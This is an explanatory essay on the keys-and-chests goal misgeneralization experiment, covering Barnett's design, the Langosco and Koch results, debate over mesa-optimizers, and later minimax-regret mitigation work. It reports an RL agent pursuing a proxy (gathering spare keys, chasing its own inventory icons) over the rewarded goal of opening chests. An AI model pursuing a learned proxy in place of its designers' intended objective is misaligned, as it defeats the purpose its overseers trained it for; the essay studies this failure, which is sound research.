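# The keys-and-chests experiment: did the agent want keys, plan badly, or follow a habit?

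## The game and the question it was built to ask

The keys-and-chests experiment tested how an artificial agent trained by trial and error behaves when its surroundings change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to move through mazes that held keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in the training mazes. When the team put the agent in mazes with plenty of keys, it kept gathering keys that could earn it no reward and delayed opening the last chests.

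At least three explanations fit the agent's behavior. The agent may value keys for their own sake, and so detour for one even when there is no chest to open (the terminal-desire reading). It may be pursuing chests, but with a bad plan that has it gather too many keys on the way (the wrong-plan reading). Or it may follow a simple rule, such as "go to the next key", that worked well while keys were scarce, without representing either keys or chests as a goal (the heuristic reading). All three predict that the agent will go after useless keys, but they differ on what went wrong inside it, and therefore on whether "wrong goal" is the right name for the failure.

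### Reward, policy and goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts one step at a time, and after each step a rule written by the designers returns a number, the reward. Langosco and colleagues write this rule as a function *R*: *S* × *A* × *S* → ℝ, which maps the state before the action, the action, and the state after it to a real number. In keys and chests, the reward is positive when the action opens a chest and zero otherwise. Training produces a policy, which turns what the agent sees into its next action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that tended to bring reward become more likely.

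The trained policy receives a picture of the maze and no reward signal. Training selects the network for scoring well on *R*. A network can do that without containing anything that resembles *R*, so all three explanations are possible.

A program generates the mazes at random, within limits that the researchers set. The training distribution describes which kinds of maze the agent meets while it learns and how often each kind appears. The test distribution describes the same for the mazes used to examine the agent afterwards. In this experiment, the training levels are key-poor, meaning they have more chests than keys, and the test levels are key-rich, meaning they have more keys than chests.

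An agent that does badly in new conditions may no longer act capably, which is called capability misgeneralization, or it may still act capably but seem to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for, which is called goal misgeneralization. The team also ran an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. They class this as goal misgeneralization because the agent still dodged and jumped well. If it had died on the way or got stuck against a wall, that would have been capability misgeneralization. The researchers think goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous of the two, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its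 capabilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one threatens only accidents.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers wrote, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to be maximizing, judging from what it does. An observer can infer a behavioural objective without looking inside the network, and the objective need not correspond to any particular thing there.

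Philosophers and economists have long distinguished a terminal goal, which someone pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which someone pursues only because it helps to reach something else. The game's rules build in this distinction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a later paper that rebuilt the game, explains that keys have no intrinsic value under the training goal but do have instrumental value, because opening a chest requires one. An agent that had learned the intended goal would want a key only to open a chest. Wanting keys for their own sake would be a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

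### Barnett's proposal

Langosco and colleagues credit the game to Matthew Barnett, who proposed it in 2019 on an online forum for AI alignment research. Barnett was responding to a recent theoretical worry. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, had pointed out that a learning algorithm is itself an optimizer, since it searches for networks that score well, and that the network it finds might also be an optimizer, one that searches through possible plans according to its own objective function. They called the learning algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer. The two objectives need not match, but nobody had a clear example of a mismatch. A few days before Barnett's post, Hubinger had suggested creating one for empirical study, and Barnett wanted the smallest environment that would produce it.

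The agent moves on a grid with walls. It automatically picks up any key it steps on, and it can carry any number of them. If it steps on a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, and both the key and the chest are used up. Any key opens any chest. Without a key, the agent gets nothing from a chest but can walk over it. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, so training pushes it to open as many as it can before the episode ends.

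With *K* keys and *C* chests, all within reach, the agent can open at most min(*K*, *C*) chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, it can open at most 3, and it needs every key to do so. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the maximum is still 3, but 7 of the keys are spare keys, meaning keys beyond the number needed to open every remaining chest. Picking up a spare key uses up steps and can never bring in reward.

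Barnett proposed making chests abundant and keys scarce during training. The agent then has little need to look for chests, because it will nearly always run into one on the way to the next key, so a network that has learned only to chase keys will still collect its reward. Barnett hoped that the agent would learn just this simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible. He added that one could limit the number of steps in a training episode so that the agent almost never ran out of keys to collect. He gave no reason for the limit, but a plausible reason is that an agent that had cleared the maze of keys and still had some in hand could earn more reward only by looking for chests. Training would then begin to teach it to seek chests, which the design was meant to avoid.

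For the test he would reverse the ratio, with many keys and few chests, and he expected the agent to spend all its time on keys and earn no reward. He also wanted the test maze to be much larger than any in training. If the agent navigated it easily and picked up many keys but opened few or no chests, incompetence could not explain the result. He also proposed comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, a perfect key-collector and a perfect chest-opener, to see which it resembled. At least one reader doubted the prediction for an agent that can see the whole maze at once.

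A commenter on Hubinger's plans had meanwhile come up with the same design in general terms. If an agent must do X in order to do Y, and is rewarded for Y, it may learn to value both. If X is then made much easier, the agent may do X and neglect Y. The commenter read Barnett's proposal right afterwards and recognized it as an example of this design.

The two versions give the agent slightly different goals. Barnett's agent wants only keys and opens a chest only when one is in its path, while the commenter's agent values both keys *and* chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also uses a proxy that rewards both, and notes that in most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the best strategy under this proxy is to take long detours to reach all the keys, delaying the chests. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained usually left its last chest until it had the keys, and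 only occasionally abandoned chests altogether. It looks more like the mixed case than like Barnett's forecast, in which the agent gets no reward at all. They describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is somewhere between the two goals.

### The appetite for calories

Barnett considered his game's resemblance to human evolution a bonus. Calories were scarce while humans were evolving. They are no longer scarce for most people, but people still crave them, sometimes so much that it harms their ability to reproduce. In this analogy, natural selection corresponds to the training algorithm, reproduction to opening chests, and calories to keys. An ancestor who ate whatever rich food turned up would have reproduced about as well as one who calculated how each meal would affect the number of his descendants. Their results would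 have differed only once food became plentiful.

Biologists call this pattern evolutionary mismatch. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, describe it as a state in which an organism that evolved in one environment develops a trait that harms its fitness or well-being in another. Their scheme has three parts: the ancestral environment, the novel environment and the trait under study. In the game, these correspond to the key-poor levels, the key-rich levels and the gathering of keys.

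One of the first comments under Barnett's post described the reverse case, in which things that were abundant in the ancestral environment, such as sunlight and in-person company, have become scarce. The commenter observed that people need these things for healthy development and many lack them, though they do not put much effort into getting them. There was no selection pressure for a strong drive to seek things that were always available.

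The comment describes the other half of the experiment. Between training and test, keys go from scarce to plentiful while chests go from plentiful to scarce. Keys play the role of calories, and chests the role of sunlight. An agent might fail the test because it is drawn too strongly to keys or because it never had to learn to seek out a chest, and the two failures could look much the same on screen.

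Langosco and colleagues also use the evolutionary comparison to explain why a learner might settle on a proxy. Humans, they write, tend to care more about food or love than about maximizing the number of their descendants. They argue that a hard goal in a complicated world comes with many sub-goals that are simpler to pursue or are rewarded more often. They credit the point to Singh and others (2010), who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. So a proxy goal need not be a defect as long as conditions stay the same.

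The analogy is weak evidence about what the agent values. It makes the terminal-desire reading feel natural because everyone has wanted sweet food without thinking of their descendants. Vlad Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, has remarked that people experience their own goals and motivations directly, and that neuroscientists can study how these work in the brain. Nobody can directly experience whatever goals the network in the maze may have. A moth circling a lamp is also misled by a mismatch between old surroundings and new, but few people would infer that it values lamps.

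### Would a key-collector be an inner optimizer?

Mikulik was also among the first to answer Barnett's post. He thought the environment was one of the best proposed so far, simple and easy to extend, and compelling if it worked as predicted. But he was not sure that gathering keys would be enough evidence to count the agent as a mesa-optimizer if its policy was too simple, and he saw room for philosophical disagreement about this. He still wanted the experiment done, because people would then have "a concrete agent to disagree about".

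Barnett agreed and said this was why he wanted the two hand-written agents for comparison. Another commenter asked why it should matter whether the agent performs some kind of search internally, since the argument for risk needs only that an agent's capabilities carry over to new conditions while its objective does not. Mikulik replied that he had not meant to suggest that mesa-optimization was what mattered. A successful demonstration would show a failure of inner alignment, meaning a mismatch between what the training rewards and what the trained system pursues, and he found that exciting enough, even though it would not necessarily produce a mesa-optimizer.

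By the end of 2019 Barnett had moved further in this direction than his critic. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* he applied the definition of an optimizer used by Hubinger and his co-authors to his own game. They define it as a system that searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A small network that always steps towards the nearest key does not meet this definition, he wrote, because it is "just applying a heuristic". He doubted that humans meet it either, since most human behaviour involves no explicit search, although humans were supposed to be the standard example. He preferred the term "malign generalization", which describes the bad outcome without making a claim about the mechanism that causes it. A commenter again argued that the case for risk does not depend on the definition of mesa-optimization. One can define the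 objective by what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having goals when this is a good way to predict it.

An agent that does no search can therefore still be harmful, but what happens inside it still matters, and both men gave reasons why. Barnett observed that if researchers hope to find a network's objective with interpretability tools (methods for reading what a network computes), they will have a much harder time when the network has no explicit objective. Mikulik, in a separate exchange, distinguished a system that looks as if it optimizes for something from one that internally uses an evaluation of that thing to make its decisions. Only with the second description can an observer explain why talk of goals works for that system, and therefore where to expect it to fail. Anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do in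 a third kind of maze, such as one with no chests or with keys behind a long detour, needs to know whether its moves are driven by an evaluation of keys or by a reflex.

Mikulik also separated two claims combined in the term "mesa-optimizer". He was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, but he wanted to keep the claim that whatever goals they do have will generally differ from the reward. When a commenter on Barnett's second post urged people to worry about the middle ground, where an agent can sensibly be called goal-directed without assuming it does an explicit search, he said that they basically agreed.

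Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. They also acknowledge that objectives other than the ones they name might explain their agents' behavior. For their purposes, it was enough that a plausible proxy existed. The follow-up tests they ran to choose between possible objectives were on the CoinRun agent.

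## How the agent was trained and what it did

In 2021, a team formed through the AI Safety Camp, a programme for research projects on AI risk, built Barnett's game and trained an agent on it. jbkjr (Jack Koch's user name) and Langosco (2021) announced the results on an online forum on 23 June, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A preprint by Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the details and called the failure an objective robustness failure. Langosco and colleagues presented a later version in July 2022 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. It has a new title, and it renames the failure and defines it formally, but the passage on keys and chests hardly changed. Both papers report the same experiment, so the second is not a replication of the first.

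### The mazes

The team adapted Heist, a game from Procgen, which is a collection of simple arcade-style games used to test how well reinforcement learning agents handle levels they have not seen before. The levels vary too much for an agent to do well by memorizing a few of them. In the original Heist, the player must steal a gem hidden behind a network of locks in three colours, using keys scattered around the level, according to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the description that comes with the software.

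The adapted maze contains only keys and chests. Icons in the top right corner of the screen show the agent's inventory, which is the keys it is carrying.

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. That ratio is the only difference described in the paper. Barnett had also wanted a much larger maze for the test, but the paper mentions no change of size. A test level with *n* chests has 2*n* keys, so *n* keys are spare from the start.

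### The training

The team trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is an actor-critic method, so the network has two outputs. The actor, which is the policy, gives a probability for each possible move. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state.

Training repeats a cycle. The current policy plays for a while, and the algorithm compares what followed each move with what the critic had predicted. It then adjusts the network's weights to make a move more likely in similar states if things went better than predicted, and less likely if they went worse. It also corrects the critic's predictions.

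PPO limits how far the policy can shift in one cycle. Let *A* be the advantage of a move, meaning the amount by which it turned out better than the critic had predicted. Let *r* be the probability of the move under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that actually played. PPO maximizes the average of

min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*),

where "clip" holds *r* between the two limits. The team set ε to 0.2. Once a good move has become 20% more likely, the algorithm gains nothing by making it more likely still in that cycle. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy trying other moves.

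The agent trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, an average of about 2,000 steps per maze. A training run took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor.

The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward *t* steps in the future counts for 0.999^*t* of its full value. Training therefore favours opening a chest sooner, but only mildly, since a 50-step delay reduces the chest's value by about 5% and a 100-step delay reduces it by about 10%.

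The actor and the critic were both fed by a convolutional network, a type suited to images. The network was purely feedforward, as the team left out the memory component of the design they borrowed. They also did not use frame stacking, a common technique in which the network receives the last few pictures together. The agent therefore chose each move from the current picture alone. It could not remember having set off towards a chest, so if it kept heading for one, it did so because each new picture led to a move in the same direction.

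The picture shows each key the agent holds as an icon. To tell that it already has enough keys, the policy would have to compare those icons with the chests left in the maze. The critic plays no direct part in choosing moves after training, so the policy may make moves that lead to states the critic rates poorly.

### What the agent did

Langosco and colleagues report that on the key-rich levels, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They write "the last chest" in the main text and "any remaining chests" in the caption, so the agent may have opened some chests while it was still collecting keys.

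Suppose a test level has 8 keys and 4 chests (numbers chosen for illustration), and the agent has opened three chests and holds one key. It would finish fastest by going straight to the fourth chest. The agent in the experiment would typically have gone round the maze collecting the remaining keys first, though none of them could earn it any reward.

Occasionally, the agent turned to the key icons in its own inventory and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving the last chest or chests unopened. The icons only show the keys the agent is already carrying, so it can't pick them up.

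According to the paper, the agent usually opened its chests, but late, so it would be wrong to sum up the result as the agent collecting keys instead of opening chests. Where the paper does describe the agent leaving chests unopened, it attributes this to the icons in the corner, not to the spare keys in the maze.

Opening chests late and fixating on the icons affect reward differently. A chest opened late adds as much to an episode's undiscounted reward as one opened early, as long as the agent reaches it before the episode ends, so delay alone reduces only the discounted total. The paper also notes that gathering all the keys first brings no benefit in episode reward and would lower the time-discounted return. Fixating on the icons loses more reward because the agent never opens the remaining chests.

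### What the team did not measure

The evidence for all this is the paper's description of the agent's play, some videos, a picture of a sample level of each kind, and one plot of average return. For this environment, the paper does not report how many spare keys the agent took, what share of the chests it opened, or how often it got stuck on the icons.

The paper also does not compare the agent with an optimal player. This is a gap because collecting a spare key doesn't always require a detour. A key in the corridor leading to the last chest adds no steps, and a perfect chest-opener would pick it up too. Only a comparison of routes could show how much walking the agent wasted. Barnett's two hand-written agents would have allowed such a comparison, but the paper reports neither.

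The same team measured its other agents more closely. In one maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In CoinRun, they counted separately how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it ran past the coin to the end of the level. To see what the CoinRun critic responded to, they compared its estimates on 950 images with and without a coin in view. They report no such measurements for keys and chests, so the claim that the agent "routinely" gathers keys first rests on what they saw when they watched it.

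It is also unclear how far the result depends on the particular training run. The paper describes "an agent" and reports no repeat runs for this environment, so a second agent might not gather every key or go after the icons. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later study of the yellow-gem experiment, reports training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze. An agent's preference between colour and shape could change when it was retrained by the same procedure with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. It is not known whether the same happens with keys and chests. The agent's tendency to gather keys might be more stable than a colour preference, because it needs keys to earn any reward at all.

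### The drop in return

The only quantitative result for this environment is an appendix plot of average return over the course of training, measured on both the key-poor training levels and the key-rich test levels. Langosco and colleagues describe the test return as "much lower". They cite the plot, along with the sample levels, when they state that the agent gathers all the keys first. The plot is weak support for that claim because it shows how much reward the agent earned, not the order in which it reached keys and chests.

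The two curves are also hard to compare. The scarcer object limits the maximum return, so a comparison needs the actual counts, and the paper reports only the two-to-one ratios. For example, training levels with four keys and eight chests and test levels with four keys and two chests would both fit those ratios. A perfect player would then open four chests in training and two at test, and its return would fall by half without any fault in its behavior.

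Suppose instead that the test levels had 8 keys and 4 chests. A perfect player could then open four chests in both training and test levels, with a similar amount of work in each. In training it must reach all 4 keys and any 4 of the 8 chests, and at test it must reach all 4 chests and any 4 of the 8 keys. A large drop in return would then be a failure of the agent, but it would be hard to reconcile with the paper's description. If the agent usually opened its last chests in the end and only occasionally got stuck on the icons, its average return should have stayed fairly close to the maximum. A much lower average would suggest that it left chests unopened more often than "occasionally" implies, perhaps because the episode ended while it was still collecting keys.

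The plot is compatible with a serious loss of chests at test and also with a much smaller one. Which is closer to the truth depends on the number of objects and the length of an episode, and the paper gives neither. The scale is also slightly uncertain, because the training procedure normalized rewards and it is unclear from the caption whether the plotted returns are normalized too. The team released its code, which must set the number of objects, so it should be possible to work out the maximum returns from there.

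### How the authors described the learned objective

The paper describes the agent's learned objective as to "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". This description takes Dennett's intentional stance, so it is a claim about what the agent tends to do and is compatible with all three explanations of its behavior.

One sentence in the preprint, the caption to the sample levels, went further and described the agent as valuing collecting keys "more highly" than opening chests. The caption in the 2022 version describes the agent as routinely prioritizing the keys and does not mention what it values. The 2022 version does not explain the change. The later wording fits the evidence better, since an agent can put keys first without valuing them more, just as someone can collect all the ingredients before starting to cook without preferring ingredients to dinner.

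Koch and colleagues treat keys and chests as a different type of case from CoinRun and the mazes, and classify it under "instrumental goals". In CoinRun and the mazes, a proxy such as reaching the end of the level matched the reward perfectly in training. Collecting keys matched the reward imperfectly, because an agent that picked up keys and never touched a chest would have earned nothing.

One possible reason, noted in both papers, is that the strategy earns high reward where chests are plentiful, because the agent can then concentrate on finding keys. Langosco and colleagues added a second possible reason in 2022, that the proxy is less sparse than the intended objective, meaning the agent reaches a key more often than it opens a chest. This is plausible mainly early in training, when an agent moving at random collects any key it bumps into but opens a chest only if it already has a key.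 The difference shrinks later, since a skilled agent in a level with few keys opens about as many chests as it collects keys.

The authors acknowledged that other objectives might explain the behavior and that the work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. In the preprint, they also warned that the distinction between failures of objective and failures of capability is recent, and that a better set of categories may replace it.

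Soon after jbkjr and Langosco published their post, the user adamShimi suggested in a comment that the agent's objective might be to collect all the keys *and then* open all the chests. He asked whether the agent did open every chest in the episodes where it did not get stuck on its inventory. Nobody answered him there. His description fits the agent's usual behavior at least as well as the authors' description does. It makes opening chests part of the agent's objective, whereas theirs has the agent only "sometimes visiting" them. The share of chests opened in the episodes where the agent did not get stuck would help to choose between the two descriptions, but the team did not report it.

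## What scarce keys taught and what they left open

We can work out much of what the agent could have learned in training from the rules of the game alone. The rules also imply that the training levels gave the agent no chance to learn when to stop collecting keys.

### A count that never changes

At any moment in an episode, let *h* be the number of keys the agent holds, *k* the number of keys still lying in the maze, and *c* the number of chests still closed. Only two events change these numbers. When the agent picks up a key, *k* falls by one and *h* rises by one. When it opens a chest, it uses up a key, so *h* and *c* each fall by one. Now take the difference

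*c* − (*h* + *k*).

Picking up a key changes neither *c* nor the sum *h* + *k*, and opening a chest lowers both by one. The difference between them therefore stays constant throughout the episode, whatever the agent does.

A key-poor level with *n* keys and 2*n* chests starts with *n* more chests than keys, so *c* = *h* + *k* + *n* at every step. Closed chests therefore always outnumber the keys the agent holds by at least *n*, and the agent never has a spare key.

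Here is one way to play a key-poor level with *n* = 3:

| Event | *h* | *k* | *c* | *c* − (*h* + *k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Picks up a key | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Opens a chest | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Picks up a key | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Picks up a key | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Opens a chest | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Opens a chest | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent has used every key, and three chests are still closed. A different order of play would have led to the same end.

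With the numbers reversed, the level has six keys and three chests. The difference stays at −3 throughout, so three keys are spare from the first step. No particular key is spare, since any three will open the chests. Once the agent has picked up three keys in all, it holds one for every closed chest, however many it has opened, so further keys are useless and a perfect chest-opener would fetch none. For example, if it has opened two chests by then, it holds one key and one chest is still closed. An agent that collects all six keys before opening anything reaches *h* = 6, *k* = 0, *c* = 3, and finishes with three keys it can't use.

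### What a key was worth

With perfect play and enough time, the number of chests the agent can still open is the smaller of *h* + *k* and *c*. In a key-poor level this is always *h* + *k*, so removing a key means the agent can open one chest fewer, while removing a chest has no effect because others remain. In a key-rich level the number is always *c*, so removing a chest loses the agent one reward and removing a key has no effect.

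During training, every key was worth exactly one reward throughout each episode. Keys had only instrumental value, but because that value never varied, it was hard to distinguish from value for its own sake. The critic could have predicted the number of remaining rewards by counting keys and ignoring the number of chests. Chests mattered to its estimate only because their distance from the agent affected how soon the rewards would arrive.

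### Rules that training could not separate

Someone could write either of two rules for the agent by hand. Under the first, the agent collects every key in the maze, opening any chest on its route, and then spends whatever keys it has left. The second is identical except that the agent stops collecting once it holds a key for every closed chest. That never happens in a key-poor level, so the two rules produce the same moves and earn the same reward in every training maze. The 200 million steps of training therefore contain no evidence for one rule over the other.

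This holds for levels of any size. The difference *c* − (*h* + *k*) is positive throughout every key-poor level and negative throughout every key-rich one, so no moment in a test level has the same values of *c*, *h* and *k* as any moment in training. When keys outnumber chests, the network is therefore extrapolating from levels where chests outnumbered keys.

The agent could have learned to go to the nearest key, then to the nearest chest, and repeat. That rule works well whether keys are scarce or plentiful. In the level with six keys and three chests, an agent following it picks up three keys, opens three chests and is done. The training levels were compatible with this rule too. The counting argument explains why nothing in training corrected a tendency to gather spare keys, but it does not explain why the agent acquired one.

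### The price of delay

If two rules lead an agent to open the same chests, only timing can distinguish them. In training, an agent that fetched all the keys before opening anything could open as many chests as one that alternated between keys and chests, but it would often open its first chests later. Discounting lowered the value of chests opened later, but a delay of 50 steps takes off only about 4.9%, and a delay of 100 steps about 9.5%.

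Over a whole level the penalty is smaller still, because fetching the keys first delays some chests much more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that in a key-poor level with three keys, an alternating player opens chests at steps 15, 30 and 45, while a player who fetches the keys first opens them at steps 40, 45 and 50. Their discounted returns are about 2.91 and 2.87, a difference of 1.5%. Training therefore discourages missing a chest much more strongly than opening one late, since an alternating player who never opened the third chest would lose about a third of its return.

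The push is also inconsistent. If the keys lie close together and the chests are far away, fetching all the keys first is the fastest plan, and training rewards it. If the agent often runs into chests on its way to the next key, as Barnett expected, even a strong preference for keys may cause little delay. Gathering all the keys first is a worse plan on the test levels, but the agent did no learning there, so its losses could not change its behavior.

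A time limit could make delay more harmful, since an agent that ran out of steps would miss some chests entirely. Without the episode length, it is unclear how much this mattered in the original experiment.

### Putting key-rich levels back into training

If the agent failed because training never included spare keys, adding levels with spare keys should help. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and five colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They rebuilt keys and chests, along with two simpler games about a mouse looking for cheese, and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour.

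In their version of keys and chests, the maze is a 13 × 13 grid in which each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. Key-poor levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and key-rich levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the difference is always 7, with more chests in the first kind and more keys in the second. Because the random walls can cut off some objects, only the keys and chests the agent can reach matter. A key-poor maze could contain a reachable spare key if walls cut off nearly all its chests, but this should be rare. An episode ends when the agent has opened three chests, the most that either kind of level allows, or after 128 steps.

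The network receives the maze as five layers, which mark the walls, the mouse, the closed chests, the uncollected keys and the keys in the inventory. Held keys have their own layer, so the agent has less reason than in the original game to mistake them for keys it could still collect. If it still gathers too many keys, that mistake is a less likely explanation.

The discount factor is again 0.999, so a chest opened on the last of the 128 allowed steps is still worth about 88% of its full value. An agent that loses more than about 12% of the available return on a level must therefore have left at least one chest unopened.

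### When does a level separate two goals?

To describe the two kinds of level precisely, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare which policies are best for each goal. Write *V*(π, θ) for the discounted reward that a policy π can expect on level θ under the true goal, and *Ṽ*(π, θ) for what it can expect under a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

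argmax *Ṽ*(π, θ) ⊆ argmax *V*(π, θ).

Training on such a level does not discourage the agent from maximizing the proxy. A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes the proxy return gets a true return more than *C* below the best possible.

In one of the cheese games, for example, the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can reach the corner and stay there without ever getting the cheese.

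In keys and chests, the team's proxy rewards both objects. It might give 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. The team never trained an agent on this reward and used it only to describe what an agent might appear to be pursuing.

If η = ½ and we ignore the discount, an agent in a level with 3 keys and 10 chests can earn at most 3 × ½ + 3 × ½ = 3 under the proxy, by collecting all three keys and opening three chests. A perfect chest-opener does the same. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent can earn up to 10 × ½ + 3 × ½ = 6.5 under the proxy, while a chest-opener that takes only the three keys it needs earns 3. An agent maximizing the proxy would also collect every key before opening the last chest, because opening that chest ends the episode.

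The proxy has to include some reward for chests. If it rewarded only keys, one of the best policies in a key-poor level would be to collect the three keys and then stand still. Because that policy earns no true reward, even key-poor levels would distinguish the two goals, and training would penalize that policy heavily.

Even with the mixed proxy, key-poor levels are only approximately non-distinguishing. The proxy rewards keys on pickup, so it favours fetching them somewhat earlier than the true goal does. The best order of some moves therefore differs between the two goals, and the true return differs by the small loss from delay calculated earlier. The team classified levels by their counts of keys and chests, without checking the layout of each maze.

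### Why a few key-rich levels may not be enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels. Training is never perfect, so the team assume that it finds a policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best possible. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, meaning the levels the agent faces after training. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

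Theorem 1 concerns the case α ≤ ε. In that case there is a policy π with all of these properties:

*V*(π, training) ≥ max *V*(·, training) − ε

*Ṽ*(π, deployment) = max *Ṽ*(·, deployment)

*V*(π, deployment) < max *V*(·, deployment) − β*C*.

The policy does well enough in training to count as a success, but in deployment it pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than β*C* of the true return.

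The proof constructs such a policy. The policy always does what is best for the proxy, and on distinguishing levels it does so in a way that is bad for the true goal. It loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the margin. In deployment it loses more than *C* on a share β of the levels.

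Suppose training gets within 2% of the best possible average return and 1% of the levels are key-rich. A policy that earned nothing on the key-rich levels would lose at most 1% of the average return, so training could still produce it. An agent that gathers too many keys but still opens some chests would lose even less.

Theorem 1 establishes only that such a policy can exist. Whether training finds it depends on which policies the network and the algorithm tend to produce, and the team deliberately leave this out of the model. The theorem also doesn't require the policy to represent the proxy. A table listing the right move for every situation would satisfy it.

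### A maze in ten

The team trained agents on mixtures in which 0.001% to 10% of the levels were key-rich, and added baseline agents trained on either no key-rich levels or only key-rich levels. They then tested each agent on 256 key-rich levels. Ordinary training here means drawing a fresh batch of mazes from a fixed mixture each cycle and updating the policy with PPO, the algorithm Langosco and colleagues had used.

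Ordinary training kept producing agents that misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were key-rich. Each cycle used 256 mazes and 32,768 steps, and training lasted 400 million steps, so an agent trained on roughly 3.1 million mazes. At a share of 1%, about 31,000 of those mazes were key-rich, and the agent still misgeneralized even though it received the correct reward in each. At 0.001%, it would have met only about 31 key-rich mazes.

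In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Differences in penalty can't be the whole reason that keys and chests needs a larger share. Collecting too many keys often only wastes time, whereas running past the coin loses the whole reward. But in the new experiments, the game with the cheese in the corner also needed about 10%, even though a mouse that ignores the cheese there earns nothing. The other cheese game, in which the proxy is a dish that usually has the cheese on it, needed only about 1%.

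Longer training might lower the threshold, since it should shrink the margin ε. The team tested this only in the game with the dish. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, extra training brought diminishing returns, even at 1.5 billion steps.

The re-creation also strengthens the original result. Langosco and colleagues state that the behaviour in their experiments was generally consistent across several random seeds, but they give no separate figures for keys and chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues average their results over repeated runs, in a new implementation with different mazes, so the failure is unlikely to have been a quirk of one network or one piece of software.

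### Checking for incompetence

A low return on key-rich levels could also mean that the agents had stopped functioning there. But on key-poor levels the agents earned high returns, with one exception discussed below, so they had learned to move through mazes, pick up keys and open chests. The team also recorded the average number of keys in the inventory during play on key-rich levels. An agent never needs more than three keys, so a higher average suggests that it puts too much weight on them. Agents with lower true returns carried more keys on average.

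The agent's inventory is better evidence of over-collection than a drop in return alone, but it is an indirect measure. Ten keys in a small maze are hard to avoid, and an agent wandering in search of a chest would pick them up without wanting them. Comparing agents helps, because those trained on many key-rich levels walked through the same kind of maze and could also pick up keys by accident. But a lost agent wanders more than one that heads straight for a chest, so it would pick up more keys by accident. The team acknowledge that it is difficult to define a proxy goal for this game, and they use the inventory as a stand-in.

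The exception is the agent trained only on key-rich levels, which did worse than the others on key-poor ones. The counting argument applies to it in reverse. In its training, chests were always the scarce object, and it never had to find a key to open one more chest when few keys were left. It did well on the key-rich test levels, but it too was fitted to the mixture it had trained on, so a good score on those levels is not proof that an agent has learned the right goal or understood how keys and chests relate.

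### Choosing levels by regret

The team's proposed remedy is to have a second program search for levels on which the agent does badly compared with what is possible. The regret of a policy on a level is the shortfall

*G*(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret, over every possible mixture of levels, is as small as possible. If the agent wastes its time on spare keys, key-rich levels have high regret, the program selects more of them, and the agent gets the practice it was missing.

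Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for the ideal version of this method. Suppose the worst-case regret of π is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve. Then, on any deployment mixture drawn from the same space of levels,

*V*(π, deployment) ≥ max *V*(·, deployment) − ε.

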